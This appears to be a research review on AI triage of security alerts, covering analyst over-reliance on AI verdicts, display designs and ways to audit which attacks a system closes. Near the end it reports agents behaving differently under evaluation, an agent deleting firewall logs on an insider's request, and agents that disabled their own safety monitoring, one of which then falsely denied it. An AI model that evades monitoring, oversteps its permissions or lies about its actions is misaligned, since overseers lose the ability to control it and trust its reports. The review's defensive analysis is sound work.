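Only the difference in usability was statistically significant. The improvement in fixes was close to significant (*p* = 0.069) and is consistent with the participants' higher ratings for advice on what to do next. Their trust in the tool's assessment hardly changed. The difference in triage accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59). Participants usually judged only two or three of the five warnings in the 15 minutes they had, so Johnson and colleagues call the accuracy result uninformative and do not claim that the versions were equally good.

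An earlier study by the same team did compare a language model's explanations with a conventional tool's ordinary messages. Twenty people judged warnings from screenshots. Those who used the language model first judged 52% correctly with it and 56% with the conventional tool. For those who used the conventional tool first, the figures were 30% with the language model and 24% with the conventional tool. Neither difference was significant, but 13 of the 20 preferred the language model's explanations, some of which described false warnings as real flaws.

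Every case in these studies began with a warning from the scanner, so participants could catch false positives but not flaws the scanner had missed.

### Novices who could question the system

One security study found a clearer benefit. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave people a language model that they could question while judging emails or network traffic. None of the participants were professional analysts. The 24 people in the network task, all with computer science backgrounds, caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with GPT-4, which caught 50% by itself.

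In that task, when participants had a wrong answer and received correct advice, they corrected the answer 14 times and kept it six times, so relative AI reliance was 0.70. They also gave up a correct answer five times after wrong advice. Tariq and colleagues do not report how often participants kept a correct answer after wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is unknown.

The 34 people who judged emails used a weaker model, Llama 2 7B, and improved less. The odds that they followed the model's verdict were almost five times as high when it was worded confidently. Confident wording helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong.

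The study used very few cases. In the network task, each person judged two cases alone and then two different cases with the model, always in that order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also had no group that saw only a verdict, with no explanation or chance to ask questions. It does show that advice can help inexperienced people find attacks, which makes it harder to generalise from the misses in Microsoft's trial.

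### More agreement, but no better judgement

Research outside security has more often measured the effect of explanations separately from that of verdicts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses. One covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The other found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

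Their own experiment shows how explanations can improve overall accuracy without helping people spot errors. They asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system gave advice that was correct 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or both.

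| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw more information followed the AI more often, and because it was usually right, they made more correct decisions. They did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Even the best group got fewer than 75% of decisions right, the score they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice.

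Showing people the two separate verdicts significantly reduced how often they rejected wrong advice, while the explanations had no measurable effect on this. When the verdicts agreed, showing them lowered the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When they conflicted, showing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

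A triage report may have a similar effect if it lists several reassuring searches. Analysts may count them as independent confirmation even if they all relied on the same bad assumption, such as that an outdated list of scheduled jobs was current. Nobody has tested this with security analysts, and the car buyers had no professional training and no way to investigate further.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found in an experiment that people relied on predictions more when they came with explanations written by language models, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, though that analysis was exploratory and the finding needs confirmation.

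*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that could answer the question Microsoft's trial left open. Participants see the prediction and its explanation at different stages, so researchers can measure the effect of each. In a triage experiment, analysts could judge an email before seeing the system's verdict, again after seeing it, and a third time after reading the reason for it. The experiment would still need a comparison group, because making a judgment before seeing the verdict may itself make people more careful.

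### Systems whose mistakes lean one way

In Microsoft's trial, the agent made equal numbers of both kinds of mistake. A system trained on unbalanced data may make mostly one kind. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to such a system by asking 46 participants to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe.

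The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and another mostly on dengue cases, so the second predicted dengue too often. Each participant judged 60 patients with each model, before and after seeing its advice. Half of each model's advice was wrong, so only the pattern of mistakes differed.

| Average rate | Balanced model | Model that favoured dengue |
|---|---|---|
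| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants mostly ignored the model that favoured dengue. This protected them from its mistakes, but they also rejected its advice when it was right. Their first answers still moved towards dengue as the experiment went on, even though they gave those answers before seeing the model's advice for each patient.

A detector that raises too many false alarms is like the dengue model, which also predicts a rare problem too often. Analysts who learn to ignore the detector will also ignore its correct warnings, much as Alahmadi and colleagues describe in alarm burnout. A triage agent that calls too many alerts benign makes the opposite mistake, which this experiment did not test. But if analysts' judgement drifts the same way, reading "benign" verdicts all day could make them less likely to suspect an attack, even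 when they later judge an alert on their own. The experiment did not test explanations either, so it is unclear whether they would reduce the drift.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

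This could explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. An explanation is worth checking when it lets people spot a mistake quickly, but they gain little if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem. A maze is a favourable case because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it crosses a wall. A security alert can be harder to check because its evidence may be incomplete or false.

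The payments in Microsoft's trial gave analysts little reason to check "benign" verdicts. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on both points and speed. Accepting all 20 "benign" verdicts without reading the emails would have earned 19 of the 23 available points. Judging by the error rates, the Aware group averaged about 18.5 points on these emails and the control group about 15.7, so accepting every verdict was both faster and better paid.

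In a real SOC, a missed attack can cost far more than four times as much as a false alarm, so checking may be worthwhile for the organisation. But an analyst whose manager counts closed tickets has much the same incentive as the analysts in the trial. The 46% miss rate might be lower in a SOC that rewards analysts for finding the agent's mistakes.

"Benign" verdicts may also be harder to check. In one of Bono's "malicious" examples, the agent pointed to a link that an analyst could inspect in a fake DocuSign message. In a "benign" example, it mainly reported finding no signs of phishing, and an analyst would have to repeat the investigation to check that. This difference might partly explain why wrong "benign" verdicts did more harm, but the trial did not test it.

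If analysts miss mistakes because checking takes too much effort, a "benign" explanation should cite a specific fact that makes the activity harmless and link to a current record of it. For web-02, that record would be the log entry showing that the maintenance script ran at 02:14 that night. The agent could not have linked to such an entry, because the script had not run since June.

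## What gets analysts to check a verdict themselves?

A link to the log entry behind a "benign" verdict helps only if the analyst opens it. Making verdicts easier to check can encourage this, and it reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The task can also be designed to make analysts think for themselves before they can close the alert. Psychologists call such a design a cognitive forcing function. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and time-outs for reconsidering a diagnosis.

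### Deciding before seeing the verdict

People often form a judgement by adjusting from the first thing they saw, a habit called anchoring. An analyst who first sees the verdict "benign" may look only for reasons to agree. If analysts have to decide before they see the system's verdict, they must read the evidence, and any disagreement with the system becomes visible.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make a first decision that they could later revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often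 participants chose the right ingredient to replace.

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that making people decide first works better than making them wait briefly.

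Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 when the AI was right. If the same rates applied to 1,000 triage verdicts, 50 of them wrong, analysts would correct about ten more mistakes and reject about 48 more correct verdicts. If the mistakes were missed attacks and the rejected verdicts led to needless escalations, this would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did about five times as much harm as a needless escalation, which is probably true in most SOCs.

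Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the success rate of people who enjoy effortful thinking rose from 2% to 11% with forcing, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. The two groups' gains were much closer in choosing which ingredient to remove.

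*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of deciding first may not last. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases, and the AI's assessment of the last one contradicted the witnesses. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it, 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. In a second experiment with 260 people, the figures for that step were 31% and 30%.

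In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 gave the right answer, and 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a SOC, an analyst with similar doubts might still escalate the alert, which would prevent some of the harm.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and a third party settling disagreements. A SOC could record the analyst's first judgement and send the alert to a colleague if the agent disagrees. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts missed far fewer of the attacks it had called benign. But an analyst who decides first has to investigate the alert without help, which uses up most of the time the agent was meant to save. This approach therefore works better for a limited number of ambiguous alerts than for the whole queue.

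### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also leave out the verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it.

Suppose someone installs remote-control software on a payroll clerk's laptop at 17:40. Either the help desk or an intruder could have done it. One way to measure how strongly a finding supports one explanation over the other is its weight of evidence:

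weight = log₂ [*P*(finding if an intruder did it) / *P*(finding if the help desk did it)].

A positive weight points to an intruder and a negative one to the help desk. The probabilities below are invented.

| Finding | If an intruder | If the help desk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program has a valid signature | 90% | 99% | −0.1 |
| The clerk opened an email attachment six minutes earlier | 40% | 5% | +3.0 |
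| A help-desk ticket exists | 2% | 80% | −5.3 |
| No ticket exists | 98% | 20% | +2.3 |

If the ticket search times out, its result has a weight of zero. Analysts can also see from the weights that the ticket is the most useful thing to check, since finding one would change the assessment more than anything else in the table.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a display based on weight of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI, but were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that the decisions took no longer.

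Leaving out the recommendation may also protect professionals from bad advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as they had been without it. Cognitive forcing may be less effective against biased advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on mental health emergencies in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of such advice.

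Analysts may need help finding the evidence even when no verdict distracts them. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) listened to five junior analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. The researchers then built a tool around four kinds of information: whether the alert matters for this customer, related alerts, the machine's behaviour, and signs of an attack. In a second experiment, with four other analysts and 36 investigations, the tool helped analysts collect more relevant information about attacks with fewer actions.

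In an earlier evaluation, Kersten and colleagues found that following the same four steps raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. That would take an analyst who is right 60% of the time to about 80%. Such a checklist can therefore save effort and make the investigation more thorough, although these studies involved few analysts.

### ContextBuddy: choosing which evidence to show

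*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information is useful for each kind of alert. For a new alert, it might select packet counts and leave out packet contents.

Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with each of three displays. One display showed all the available information, another showed only what ContextBuddy selected, and the third let participants switch between the two. The table shows how many of the 13 classified each kind of alert correctly.

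| Kind of alert | All information | Selection only | Able to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attack | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Clearly harmless | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Difficult false positive | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Difficult missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Total out of 52 | 34 (65.4%) | 45 (86.5%) | 34 (65.4%) |

With the selection, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, and the average time per alert fell by 24%, from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false positives, and only one was on the difficult missed attack. The study is therefore weak evidence that ContextBuddy helps people notice attacks they would otherwise miss.

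The benefit disappeared when participants could switch between the two views. They said that for difficult alerts the views pointed to different or uncertain answers, and some didn't know which to follow. Participants always used this display last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

All three displays seem to have shown evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. The comparison therefore tests the choice of evidence, not whether leaving out the recommendation helped.

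Singh and colleagues also tested ContextBuddy with simulated analysts, programs that requested information and classified alerts. With ContextBuddy's help, their F1 scores rose by 2.5% on one public dataset and 9% on another. The programs accepted a suggestion whenever it made them more confident, so these results show that the selected information was useful for classification, but not how people would use it. ContextBuddy had also learned from these programs. If it learned instead from real analysts who skip relevant evidence, it might learn to leave that evidence out.

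### Controls, summaries and detail on request

A counterfactual control lets the analyst change a detail of the case and see whether the verdict changes. For web-02, it could have shown that the agent would close the alert if the shell started at 02:14 but escalate it if the shell started at 03:14. An analyst who wondered why might have found the old maintenance instruction. The analyst would still have had to check whether the maintenance script was running, because the control shows only what the verdict depends on.

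In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared such controls with three other formats. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each format. The combined format showed a confidence bar above a written reason that participants could open.

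| Format | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual controls | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Bar, with reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Counterfactual controls took the most time and effort. Participants found the combined format less demanding, and one analyst called it "layered, not overwhelming". It was about as accurate as the counterfactual controls (the difference was not significant).

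Every group received explanations, so the study cannot show whether any of the formats was better than none. It also doesn't report how often the advice was wrong, or separate results for those cases. If the advice was usually right, a format could have scored well just by persuading more people to agree. Rajhans calls the changes of mind with the combined format "justified", but counts every change and doesn't report how many were correct. Participants also decided much faster than those in ContextBuddy's study, so they had little time to investigate.

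Showing details on request helps only if people request them, and the analysts at Sandia rarely opened explanations. What the display hides until people click also matters. People who never clicked in Buçinca and colleagues' click-to-see design had to decide for themselves, whereas those who never clicked in Rajhans's combined format still saw the system's confidence and could agree with the system.

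A summary can also leave out part of the reasoning so that the reader has to complete it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested such partial explanations with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but according to *AI Watchdog*, full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that shortening an explanation does not alone make people check it more carefully.

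### Asking analysts for a reason

Many SOCs already expect analysts to write down why they closed an alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve working analysts 30 minutes to judge six real cases without AI help. Of 72 possible verdicts, 60 were correct, but only 22 of those came with a correct reason. Another 35 came with a wrong or vague reason, and three came with none.

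The 22 correct reasons make up 31% of all 72 decisions, 37% of the 60 correct verdicts, and 39% of the 57 correct verdicts that came with an explanation. The paper's abstract uses the last figure.

Results varied greatly between cases. All twelve analysts recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained why. Eleven correctly dismissed traffic from software developers' machines, but only one mentioned the developer tests that a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Some analysts only repeated the alert's name. Many complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of the organisation's machines.

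Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The grading was also partly subjective. One of the three reviewers rejected "developer test", the only accepted explanation of the developer case, as too vague. The correct verdicts are not entirely certain, because the paper lists one case as a false alarm in its main table but as a true alarm in a footnote.

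Requiring a written reason may not make people think harder. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. The group with no defence followed 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions. A warning shown at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%, but the group that also had to write a reply to the warning did not differ significantly from the group with no defence. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

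An analyst can also copy a triage agent's rationale into the note, which would then look well reasoned without showing what the analyst had checked. A specific question, such as "Which record shows who installed this program?", would be harder to answer without looking at the records, and a reviewer could check the answer.

Training a system on past closures is also risky. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts judged 45 alerts to be false alarms, but four of those (9%) were real threats. That rate would be lower in ordinary work, where real threats are much rarer than in the study, but a system trained on such closures would still learn to label some attacks as harmless.

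A system trained on the eleven correct verdicts about the developers' machines might learn that all traffic from those machines is harmless, even though the firewall rule covered only certain tests. It might then close an alert about an intruder on one of them. Adding the analysts' written reasons to the training data would not help, because ten of the eleven analysts gave a wrong reason or none. A SOC could reduce this risk by training only on closures for which someone has confirmed both the verdict and the reason.

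### Two displays for one alert

For the payroll laptop, suppose the help desk installs such software 100 times as often as intruders do. Given the valid signature and the email attachment, the probability that an intruder installed it is about 7%. Finding a help-desk ticket would lower that to about 0.2%, and confirming that no ticket exists would raise it to about 26%. The agent searched for a ticket, but the search timed out. The table shows two ways to display this alert.

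| Part of the display | Version that invites agreement | Version that puts missing evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Top line | "Benign, 93% confidence" | "Unknown: who installed this program. The ticket search timed out." |
| Evidence | "Valid signature. Common support tool. No known malicious addresses." | For the help desk: valid signature, common support tool. For an intruder: attachment opened six minutes earlier. |
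| Next step | A highlighted "Confirm and close" button | "Is there a help-desk ticket?", with a link to repeat the search |
| Agent's verdict | Visible from the start | Hidden until the analyst decides |
| Further detail | The full report, in a separate file | Each search and its result, one click away |
| If analyst and agent disagree | The analyst's decision stands | A second analyst reviews the alert |

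An analyst who reads the first version could close the alert in seconds without learning about the attachment or the failed search. This is so even though everything in that version is true and 93% is a reasonable estimate. The second version starts with the fact that would help most in deciding the case.

Researchers have tested some features of the second version, but nobody has tested the whole design.

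| Feature | Support |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the verdict | Tested outside security. First judgements improved, but the advantage largely disappeared once people saw wrong advice. |
| Evidence for both sides, with no recommendation | Tested outside security, with better decisions. |
| Detail on request | Tested with 24 people on simulated alerts, but with a confidence bar on top and no separate results for wrong advice. |
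| Missing evidence on the top line | Only reasoned. The closest evidence is that timely warnings helped people resist a manipulative chatbot. |
| A specific question with a link | Only reasoned, from the finding that people check more when checking is easy. |
| A second analyst for disagreements | Only reasoned. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar but did not test it. |

The second version also takes longer. If repeating the search and reading the evidence takes three minutes, 50 such alerts a day would take two and a half hours. Analysts might start ignoring the top line if it appeared on every alert, since some log or search result is nearly always missing. A SOC could show it only when the missing fact might change the decision, as the ticket would here.

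## How can an organisation find out which attacks its system closes?

A better display helps only with alerts that an analyst opens. When a system closes an alert on its own, usually nobody opens it. To learn which attacks it has missed, an organisation therefore has to search for them, and needs figures that would reveal them.

### Figures that hide missed attacks

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 alerts a day concern attacks. The table compares two invented triage systems with a program that closes every alert.

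| | System A | System B | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Attack alerts escalated | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Attack alerts closed | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of closures that were right | 99.94% | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| Fall in analysts' workload | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of attack alerts missed | 60% | 10% | 100% |

The program that closes every alert saves the most work. It also has the highest accuracy, because almost all alerts are harmless. System A misses six times as many attack alerts as System B, but only the last percentage makes the difference obvious. Similarly, the method that sent analysts the fewest alerts (8.5%) in ALERT-BENCH closed more than half of the attack alerts, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

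The share of attacks missed is therefore the most important figure, but a SOC needs to report it together with the share of alerts escalated, because a system can avoid missing any attacks by escalating every alert. To compare filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend fixing the rate of missed attacks and measuring how much each filter shortens the queue. They also define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that never receive a decision. A SOC should count only decisions made by people, because otherwise automatic closing brings this rate to zero.

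A SOC should also measure the time from the first alert about an attack until a person looks into it. Suppose a system closes 39 alerts about an intruder and escalates the fortieth three weeks later. It has missed 97.5% of the attack alerts but none of the attacks, and neither figure measures the delay. At the Irish health service, the delay was at least six weeks.

The average time an attack takes to reach a person can mislead because an attack that nobody has noticed has no end time and is left out. Suppose a SOC runs ten test attacks. Six reach a person in 20 minutes, one takes five hours and three never reach anyone. The average for the seven that reach someone is one hour. The SOC would give more information by reporting that six of the ten reached a person within an hour.

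### How many closed alerts to read

The simplest way to look for missed attacks is to read a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the system closes 9,500 alerts a day, and an analyst reads 300 of them and finds no attacks. If a share *p* of all closures concerned attacks, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews would be

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 300 reviews, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the analyst can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 1% of closures. One per cent of the 9,500 daily closures is 95. Only ten attack alerts arrive each day in the example, so the system could be closing all of them and still produce this result.

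As a rule of thumb, finding no attacks in *n* reviews of closed alerts gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the share that are attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. Even then, the system could still be closing almost one attack alert a day.

The same sample of 300 can hardly distinguish the two systems in the table, because it would contain no attacks 83% of the time with System A and 97% of the time with System B. A SOC could add up its results over time, but at 300 reviews a week it would need almost two years to reach 30,000. By then it would probably have changed the model, the instructions and many of the exceptions, so the total would not describe the current system.

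Random reviews are better at finding common faults. If a badly written exception wrongly closed 2% of all alerts, a sample of 300 alerts would contain about six of them.

### Reading the doubtful closures first

An analyst is more likely to find missed attacks by focusing on alerts that were unusual or that the system closed on little evidence. These include alerts for which a search failed or returned nothing, a log was missing, or the system had few similar cases to compare. In ALERT-BENCH, when an agent had found no records, its decision to close an alert was about twice as likely to be wrong as other closures.

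Suppose 500 of System A's 9,500 closures are doubtful in one of these ways, and that these include five of the six missed attack alerts. If an analyst reads 250 of the doubtful closures and 50 of the other 9,000, still 300 reviews in total, the chance that the sample includes at least one missed attack rises from 17% to 97%.

The SOC can still estimate the total if it records how it chose the sample. The analyst read half of the doubtful closures, so each attack found there represents two. Each attack found among the others represents 180, because the analyst read one in 180. Finding three attacks among the doubtful closures and none among the others gives an estimate of six.

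That estimate is rough. Even if analysts find no attacks in fifty reviews, up to 6% of the larger group could be attacks, which would be more than 500 alerts. The SOC should still read some ordinary-looking closures, because it has no other way to check whether it has chosen the right signs of doubt.

The signs should come from the record of the investigation as well as the system's confidence. For web-02, the timed-out search, the missing firewall log and the long-unused exception could each have put the alert in the doubtful group, whatever the system's confidence.

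### Reviewers who don't know the verdict

Reviewers should judge an alert before they see the system's verdict or the reason for it. Bono found that analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far more attacks when they saw a wrong "benign" verdict. The SOC should also mix in alerts that the system escalated, because reviewers who know that the system closed every alert they are reviewing can infer the verdict even when the screen hides it.

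Another drawback of closed alerts is that they contain hardly any attacks. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

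Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Their participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The rate would be even lower in an audit of System A's closures, where fewer than one alert in 1,000 would concern an attack.

Planted cases may counter this. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice periods with common targets and immediate feedback. People then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. Airport security uses a related method: software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

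The researchers attributed the effect to people becoming more willing to report a target, not better at recognising one. A SOC that plants attacks among the alerts under review should therefore expect more false alarms too. The experiments used pictures and office email, so it is uncertain how much security analysts would benefit.

Planted cases also measure how often reviewers recognise attacks. Suppose a SOC mixes 30 known attacks into the 300 closed alerts, and the reviewers recognise 24 of them, or 80%. If they find no attacks among the original 300, the upper limit on the share of closed alerts that involve attacks rises from 1% to 1%/0.8, or 1.25%.

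### Planting attacks in the live system

A SOC can test the triage system in the same way, by carrying out harmless versions of real attacks and seeing which of the resulting alerts the system closes. This takes much less work than a random review, which has to find a few attacks among thousands of harmless alerts, because every planted case helps measure how often the system closes attacks.

Suppose a SOC runs 60 test attacks, each of which raises one alert.

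| Test attack | Alerts raised | Alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 20 | 0 |
| Break-in through a web server | 20 | 1 |
| Login with a stolen password | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 6 |

The system closed 10% of the alerts. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 20%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 380 tests. If a new version of the system closed three of 60 alerts, the SOC could not conclude from these totals that the new version was better.

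The total also depends on the mix of tests. If half of the real attacks used stolen passwords and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the expected miss rate would be about 14%. The interval assumes that the tests are independent. The SOC would learn little more from sixty copies of the same phishing email than from one.

Where it is safe, testers should carry out the attack on a real machine instead of inserting an invented alert into the queue. A triage agent that investigates an invented alert will find no matching activity in the logs, so it may close the alert for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real attack. Carrying out the attack also shows whether it raised no alert, raised one that the triage system closed, or raised one that an analyst dismissed after escalation. Only the second case counts as a miss by the triage system.

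*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American and other partners, contains official advice on such tests. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software reacts to alerts automatically, for example by isolating a machine. The agencies recommend repeating tests of well-known techniques to track improvement, and occasionally testing new ones. Their examples include scanning the network from inside and copying passwords from a Windows computer's memory.

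### When tests stop resembling attacks

A test is easier to pass when the system can recognise it, for example because the machine has "test" in its name or the exercise takes place on the first Monday of every month. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn that agents based on language models may behave differently during evaluation.

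An agent can also spoil a test if it finds a calendar entry authorising the exercise, because it will correctly conclude that the activity is harmless and close the alert. The SOC should therefore keep the authorisation somewhere the agent can't search. A few named people still need to know about the test, so that analysts don't shut down an important server in response.

Those people also need to remove any exceptions they created for the exercise. The Illinois SOC's forgotten test scanner shows how long such arrangements can last. If the triage system learns from closed cases, the SOC should keep the tests out of the training data, or the system may learn that this kind of attack is harmless.

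Replaying past incidents avoids some of these problems. The SOC stores the logs of a real attack and the ordinary activity around it, then runs them through each new version of the system. ALERT-BENCH uses the same method with recorded attacks. Because every version receives the same cases, even a small collection can show that an update closes an alert that the previous version escalated.

The replay must use only information that was available to the system at the time of the attack. A database of known threats may now list an address that nobody had reported that day, and the SOC may have written a detection rule after the incident. Either would make the attack too easy to detect. For systems that learn from data, Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on earlier alerts, testing on later ones and reporting how performance declines over time.

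A collection of past incidents also leaves out every attack that nobody discovered, and these may be the quietest ones. The collection may be small too, because successful attacks are rare. Engineers who see the same cases repeatedly may adjust the system to pass them without improving how it handles other attacks. Keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly reduces this risk.

Old logs may no longer exist when the SOC needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations new to detection start by keeping logs for at least a year for administrative and security events and 90 days for background information. Investigators often need the background logs to tell an attack from harmless activity, so the SOC should copy all the logs of a confirmed incident before they expire.

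### Undoing a wrong closure

Finding a missed attack helps little if the same exception keeps hiding others, so exceptions should expire unless someone renews them. With a 90-day limit, the exception that the engineer added for web-02 on 4 March would have expired on 2 June. Even if someone had renewed it then without checking, it would have expired again on 31 August, before the September attack. The extra work is modest, since a SOC with 400 exceptions would have to review four or five a day.

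Analysts also need a list of the alerts the system has closed, searchable by machine, account and outside address. The analyst who investigated web-01 could then have seen that the system had closed an alert about the same activity on web-02 in the same minute.

When someone confirms an attack, the system should automatically reopen closed alerts that involve the same machine, account, address or unusual sequence of events. This would be safer than relying on the analyst to search for them. The system should look back several months, since the intruders in Ireland were active for eight weeks. A link through something common, such as the address of a company's mail server, could reopen thousands of alerts, so the system should give priority to rare links.

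The SOC can also link alerts by the reason they were closed. If an exception has hidden one attack, the SOC should reopen every alert that the exception closed. For web-02 that would mean about ninety alerts, which an analyst could check against the dates the maintenance script ran.

Someone must also have the authority to stop automatic closing. In the planted tests, the system closed a quarter of the alerts about stolen passwords. The SOC could send all alerts of that type to analysts until engineers fix the problem, and leave the rest of the system running. Stopping all automatic closing would return 9,500 alerts a day to analysts, who have time for about 500. The SOC should decide in advance how many missed tests would trigger a stop for one type of alert, based on its estimate of the cost of a missed attack.

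### Logs the triage system cannot change

All these checks depend on records that neither an intruder nor the triage system can alter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that machines send their logs to a separate store first, and that the SIEM collect the logs it uses from there. If the logs go to the SIEM first, errors in processing can damage them, and the store receives only the processed version. An investigator could then be unable to check the original logs.

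The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents and giving them no write access to logs. A person should approve any request to delete logs or audit records. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security update on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two OpenAI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

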